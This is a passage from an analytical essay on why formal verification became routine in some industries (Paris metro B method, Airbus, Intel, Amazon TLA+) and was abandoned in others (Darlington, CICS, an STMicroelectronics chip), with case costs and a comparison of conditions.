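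This kind of spread doesn't show that the methods work. One respondent complained that concern had moved from assessing safety to complying with rules, and others said people saw safety as paperwork. Gleirscher and Nyokabi also cite Rae and Alexander, who argue that experts' risk assessments are poor measurements of risk and more useful as descriptions of it. Amey similarly complains that software companies rushed to adopt object-oriented methods and the diagram notation UML without analysing their merits. Better evidence for formal verification might therefore have increased its adoption less than its supporters hoped.

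STPA requires no mathematics, gives its results in plain language, and covers interactions that older methods tend to miss. Yet in 2017, more than five times as many survey respondents knew failure modes analysis as knew STPA and related methods. Difficult notation can't be the reason. A new method without precedents, familiar paperwork or a firm place in the standards spreads slowly even when it is easy to learn. Formal verification has had the same disadvantages, and it also requires mathematics.

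## Industries where formal verification became routine

In a few industries, companies have used formal verification for decades. Formally verified software has controlled the trains on line 14 of the Paris metro since 1998, Airbus replaces some of its tests with proofs, and Intel verifies the arithmetic circuits in its processors. Other companies tried similar methods once and stopped, or used them only because a regulator insisted.

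### Darlington and other early cases

The twelve projects that Craigen and colleagues studied in the early 1990s included work on CICS, oscilloscopes, hospital instruments and train control in Paris. Some of the methods never got far. Lloyd's Register, which inspects ships, got a specification language called RAISE through a European research project and tried it on software that monitors ships' engines. After about eight person-months, its project manager called progress "a little disappointing".

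The hardest case was the Darlington nuclear power station near Toronto. Each of its four reactors has two independent shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a liquid that stops the reaction. In 1982 the Canadian regulator accepted in principle that computers could decide when to trigger these systems. By 1987 it had lost confidence in the software, which its reviewers found too hard to assess, and hired David Parnas to advise. Parnas wanted the code restructured. The operator, Ontario Hydro, refused because the code had a good record and rewriting it might introduce new errors.

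They settled on an inspection based on tables. One group rewrote the requirements as tables that give the correct output for each condition. For the tank, one row would pair "reading 95 or above" with "valve shut", and another "reading below 95" with "valve open". A second group derived similar tables from the code, and a third checked that the two sets agreed. They worked by hand, with no machine checking the reasoning, though they laid out some of the tables in Microsoft Excel.

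According to Parnas, the inspection found a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed. The regulator allowed full power in February 1990, but called the software unsuitable in the longer term and asked for a redesign. Ontario Hydro had originally expected computers to save it C$1 million. The shutdown computers cost C$16 million, including C$4 million for the inspection, which took about 35 person-years. The licence was at least two to three months late, and each month cost the company C$20 million in interest, so even a two-month delay cost ten times as much as the inspection.

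Some managers then put off replacing other hardware with software because they feared costs they couldn't control. Craigen and colleagues believe that Ontario Hydro would have gone back to a hardware system if that had been viable. But the company kept the method. Ontario Hydro and the reactor's designer wrote standards and built tools for it, and later used them to redesign the shutdown software, as Wassyng and Lawford describe in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods in an Industrial Project* (2003).

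### Line 14 of the Paris metro

RATP, which runs the Paris metro, also began by checking finished code. Its SACEM system, which protects trains on the suburban line RER A, contains more than 60,000 lines of code. Shortly before the system entered service in 1989, RATP became worried about the software and had it modelled in the notation Z, with help from Jean-Raymond Abrial, who had started Z. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that the model exposed about 20 unsafe scenarios, which engineers corrected before the opening.

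RATP decided to use formal methods from the start on its next project. By then, Abrial had developed the B method, in which engineers write the specification, the program and the proof together. RATP worked with the French railways, a train manufacturer and the software firm that became CLEARSY to turn Abrial's ideas into an industrial tool, Atelier B.

For the tank, an engineer using B would write an abstract machine with a variable for the valve and an operation that may set it to any value, provided the valve is shut whenever the reading is 95 or above. The engineer then refines this into a program with a definite rule, such as "if the reading is at least 95, shut the valve, otherwise open it". At each step Atelier B generates proof obligations, small theorems that must hold for the step to be correct. One would be that the program never does anything the abstract machine forbids. The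 tool proves most of these automatically, a person guides it through the rest, and a translator turns the final model into Ada or C.

The proof is worth doing only if the abstract machine differs enough from the program. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) explains that CLEARSY's engineers leave choices open in the specification so that they aren't just proving that a copy matches the original. VIPER's proof had this weakness in its treatment of arithmetic.

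Line 14 of the Paris Métro, also called Météor, opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. The supplier, Matra, used the formal method B for the safety-critical software on the trains and beside the track. In *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, Mentré (2014) compares Line 14 with the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport, a later project by the same business, by then owned by Siemens.

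| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Project finished | 1998 | 2006 |
| Lines of Ada produced | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share that needed a person's help | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Time spent on those proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

Lecomte and colleagues also report 86,000 lines of code for line 14, generated from over 110,000 lines of B. Bonvoisin reports 150,000 lines of Ada, but may be counting something different.

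According to Lecomte and colleagues, nobody found a bug in the proved software during functional validation, integration, testing on the line or the more than 20 years of operation that followed. B also replaced some of the testing. Abrial wrote in *Formal Methods in Industry: Achievements, Problems, Future* (2006) that neither project ran unit tests, only tests of the whole system, which all succeeded. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reports that the software was still in service when the line was extended that year.

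Seven person-months is remarkably little compared with the 20 person-years spent on seL4, a program a tenth as long. The figures don't cover the same work, because Mentré's leave out the time spent writing the models and the B proofs covered only properties that matter for safety. But the software was also easier to prove. A typical program of this kind runs one top-level function in every cycle, as the tank controller does, and works mostly with whole numbers, true-or-false values and tables. The engineers also wrote the program and its proof together, so they could simplify the program when a proof became difficult.

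People still do some of the reasoning. In one typical train protection system, Atelier B generated 23,000 proof obligations and proved 83% of them automatically. To help prove the rest, engineers added 3,000 mathematical rules to the prover. The tool proved 85% of these rules, leaving about 450 for people to prove by hand. A mistake in one of those 450 rules could cause the prover to accept a false theorem, so they are part of the trusted base.

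### How B spread through the railways

After line 14, suppliers could reuse their models. Alstom and Siemens, which sell a large share of the world's metro control systems, build each new system from their existing B models as far as possible. Alstom's Urbalis 400 runs on more than 100 metro lines, with 1,250 kilometres of track, and had a quarter of its market by 2020.

Mentré reports that the team building a new system for the Canarsie line in New York spent 28 person-months writing the requirements formally, then 9 each on refining them into code, on interactive proof and on functional testing. Proof took only 16% of the 55 person-months, while the specification took about half. If AI had written all the proofs with no human effort, the project would still have needed 46 person-months.

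*Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites a cost-benefit analysis of formal methods in railways from the European project 4SECURail. The analysis projected benefits of about five times the costs, but did not measure them in completed projects. The review also says that the European railway standard recommends formal methods because of their early successes in the industry. If so, the standard came after the practice and helped mainly by making it easier for other suppliers to justify.

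The most widely accepted use of B may now be checking data. A metro's software is general, and the positions of signals, switches and slopes on a particular line are stored separately. If any of this data is wrong, a proved program can still endanger a train. Engineers used to check around 100,000 items against 1,000 rules by hand. This usually took more than six months, and the data kept changing while they worked. Since 2003 CLEARSY has written the rules in B's mathematical language, so a tool can check the data in minutes and list every item that breaks a rule. Writing the rules still takes time, but engineers can reuse many of them. Lecomte and colleagues think people like this use of B because they don't have to change how they develop software.

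Railways were still extending these methods in 2026. CLEARSY's *A world first* (2025) announced that an assessor had certified Atelier B for proving the safety argument of a whole railway system at SIL 4. CLEARSY's *Safe validation of railway track topology* (2026) reports that Siemens had used its data checker on driverless metros for several years. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) applies similar checks to Europe's standard train control system and includes a plan for adding language models. The first two are vendor announcements, but they describe ordinary commercial use more than experiments.

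Maintaining a proof tool for 30 years creates its own problems. In an article in the newsletter FACS FACTS (2026), Lecomte explains that Atelier B's developers have to keep generating proof obligations in the same form, under the same names and in the same order, because any change could make it much more expensive for customers to maintain their old proofs. The tool also relies on a programming language that its makers invented, which has made it harder to persuade engineers to work on it.

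### Where B did not take hold

In 2001, RATP began replacing its old relay-based interlockings, the equipment that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes. It tried modelling their principles in B but judged this not fully adequate. According to Bonvoisin, this was because the language was too far from what signalling engineers knew and no supplier used B to develop computerised interlockings. RATP instead chose a product based on diagrams called Petri nets and verified it by model checking.

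Later RATP also lost interest in that product, because its standard computers would last less than 20 years and only one company could supply it. By 2017 RATP was planning new interlockings made partly of relays. It had kept formal verification and was adapting its proof tool to read the relay drawings.

CLEARSY had a clearer failure with the chip maker STMicroelectronics. The two companies used Event-B, a version of B for whole systems, to develop a circuit from its specification in proved steps. The circuit passed the product's tests and had about as many gates as the one designed by hand. But engineers had to describe it dozens of times at different levels of detail, and one model went through 190 versions. The work also occupied CLEARSY's best people. Lecomte and colleagues write that the technology "failed to find its audience".

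CLEARSY, which makes its money from the B method, has concluded that companies aren't particularly interested in formal methods unless a standard or a customer requires them, or they make some task about ten times faster. Its example of a customer requirement is Line 14 of the Paris Métro, and its example of the speed-up is data checking. This judgement deserves some weight because CLEARSY has every reason to describe the demand more favourably.

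### Airbus

Airbus started by verifying individual functions rather than whole programs. In a unit test, an engineer runs one function on chosen inputs and compares the results with the detailed design. In what Airbus calls unit proof, the engineer writes that part of the design as formal conditions, and a tool called Caveat tries to prove that the function meets them for every input (Souyris, Wiels et al., *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, 2009). Airbus replaced unit tests with unit proof for some of the most critical software on the A380, and the certification authorities accepted it.

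Aviation rules already require developers of critical aircraft software to write detailed requirements for each function, so Airbus's engineers mainly had to translate these into formal specifications. Each function is also short, which keeps its proof short, and the engineers can test a function in the usual way if the proof fails. Proofs about individual functions don't show that the functions together fly the aircraft safely, so Airbus still tests the integrated software.

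Airbus also uses sound static analysis to rule out general faults. In 2003 the analyser Astrée proved that the A340's main flight control program, with 132,000 lines of C, contained no run-time errors such as division by zero or overflow. The analysis took less than an hour and a half on an ordinary computer and produced no false alarms. Astrée's developers, at the École normale supérieure in Paris, achieved this by adapting the analyser to the way Airbus writes such programs, including their digital filters. The adaptation took a lot of research, but it could be reused on later aircraft whose software had the same structure, and the developers soon extended Astrée to the A380.

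Airbus doesn't appear to publish how much of its newer software it proves, so it is hard to tell whether the practice grew after the A380.

### Processors after the Pentium bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, noticed that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. The division circuit looked up values in a table that was missing five entries. Intel can't correct a circuit after selling it, so it offered replacements and set aside $475 million.

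Testing could easily miss an error in a division circuit. A division takes two numbers, and if each has 64 bits, there are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, far too many to try. But an international standard for computer arithmetic already defines the right answer to every division, so there is no dispute about what the circuit should do.

Intel built up its own formal verification group. In *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor*, Bentley (2001) reports that formal verification found more than 100 bugs in that design before manufacture. Intel's engineers believed about 20 of them would have escaped all their other checks at that stage.

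Intel went further with the Core i7, verifying the whole part of each processor core that carries out calculations. It mainly used symbolic simulation, in which a tool runs the circuit on symbols that each stand for many possible values. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) reports that the work took about 20 person-years. For this part of the chip, Intel dropped the tests that engineers normally write to cover as many cases as possible. No other case here replaced so much testing with proof. No regulator had asked for the verification, and Intel could reuse much of the work on its next processors.

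Chip designers can now buy verification tools from the same companies that sell them design software. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers lead significant advance in processor verification for CHERIoT-Ibex* describes a proof that a small processor behaves as its formal specification requires in every possible execution. Microsoft and the non-profit company lowRISC developed the processor. An undergraduate, Louis-Emile Ploix, led the verification with Professor Tom Melham, using a commercial tool. They generated the reference model from an existing specification of the instruction set. lowRISC has added the proof to the processor's public files, so other companies can use it.

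### Amazon's models of designs

Unlike the safety industries, Amazon's cloud business mostly verified models of its designs and left the code to ordinary testing. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes how the company's engineers used the notation TLA+ and its model checker on ten large systems, including storage services and databases.

Distributed storage systems keep copies of data on many computers, any of which can fail at any moment. An engineer describes how the computers exchange messages and states that no data may be lost. A model checker then searches for a sequence of events that breaks this rule. In the DynamoDB database, it found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data. The shortest example had 35 steps, and extensive reviews and testing had missed the fault.

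Finding bugs like this persuaded other teams to try TLA+. Engineers learned enough to get useful results in two or three weeks. The early users avoided the words "formal" and "verification" when they presented it to colleagues, and called it "debugging designs". TLA+ later gave engineers the confidence to make systems faster, as the proofs did for Amazon's authorization engine.

A programmer can still make a mistake when turning the model into code, and the model checker examines only a small version of the system, with perhaps three computers. A safety assessor would need more evidence. Amazon could accept these limits because it wanted fewer faults and didn't have to show anyone that none remained. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that many teams now use P, a language in which models look more like ordinary programs. Another tool compares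 records from the running system with the model, which reduces the risk of undetected mistakes but doesn't eliminate it.

### Conditions in lasting and abandoned cases

The table compares four cases in which proof became a lasting practice with three in which it did not. Darlington is in the second group because its inspection was done only once, although the use of its tabular methods continued.

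| Case | Clear specification at the start | Cost of a missed fault to whoever pays | Testing saved | Reuse | Experts | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro control (B) | Yes | Very high | Unit tests | Over 100 lines | At suppliers, RATP and CLEARSY | Accepts proof |
| Airbus | Yes, for each function | Very high | Some unit tests | Later aircraft | Inside, with research partners | Accepts proof |
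| Intel | Yes, for arithmetic | $475 million in 1994 | Most tests of one part | Later processors | Inside | None |
| Amazon's models | Written during design | High | Little | Some | Inside | None |
| Darlington | No | Very high | None | One station | Mostly learned on the job | Insisted |
| CICS | No | Moderate | Little | Many customers | Many from Oxford | None |
| STMicroelectronics chip | Changed repeatedly | Not reported | None reported | None reported | From CLEARSY | Not a factor |

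Neither severe consequences of failure nor a demanding regulator separates the industries where formal verification became routine from those where it did not. A faulty reactor shutdown system is about as dangerous as anything in engineering, yet Darlington's managers came away more reluctant to use formal verification. Intel and Amazon adopted it without a demanding regulator, while the regulators at Darlington and Sizewell B got the verification they insisted on but did not make their suppliers want more of it.

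The lasting cases have a clear specification before or during design, and in-house staff who know the method. Three of the four also saved a substantial amount of testing. Amazon didn't, but its engineers quickly benefited in another way, by finding serious faults early.

Reuse probably matters because it spreads the cost of verification, as the invented figures for the tank controller show. Verification cost the contractor £2.5 million, saved £0.8 million on testing and was worth £0.4 million in lower accident risk. If the contractor sells the same controller to ten sites, the cost and the saving on testing stay the same, but the reduction in accident risk is worth ten times as much. The total benefit rises to £0.8 million + 10 × £0.4 million = £4.8 million, and verification pays for itself from the fifth site onwards.

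AI-written proofs would make reuse less important. At the reduced cost of £0.7 million, two sites are enough even if the proof replaces no tests. A one-off system like Darlington's could then be a reasonable candidate, provided somebody had written down its requirements first.

IBM stopped using the Z notation even though CICS had many customers and the work could be reused. Z hadn't allowed IBM to drop any regular test, so a new manager could abandon it without having to restore any testing. At Intel, formal verification had replaced some testing, and a manager who wanted to stop using it on the Core i7's successors would have had to rebuild that testing.

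Seven cases are too few to separate six conditions, especially when several of the conditions tend to occur together. Some conditions may also be results of success. A company that likes a method trains more experts and reuses its models, so finding experts and reused models years later doesn't show that they made the method last. Most of the accounts come from people who used, sold or developed the methods. RATP helped to create Atelier B, CLEARSY sells it, and Intel's and Amazon's engineers were describing their own work. Whether anyone finds a bug also depends on how hard people look, although two decades of daily service on line 14 is a demanding test.

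Comparisons within one organisation are more informative because fewer things vary. CLEARSY's experts succeeded with B on metro software but failed with a close relative of B on a chip, where the model kept changing and every change had to pass through many levels of detail. RATP used B for train control but not for interlockings, although a fault could be just as deadly in either and both involved the same authorities and RATP experts. The difference was whether the suppliers and signalling engineers could work in the notation. That condition isn't in the table, but an organisation could check it before paying for any proofs.
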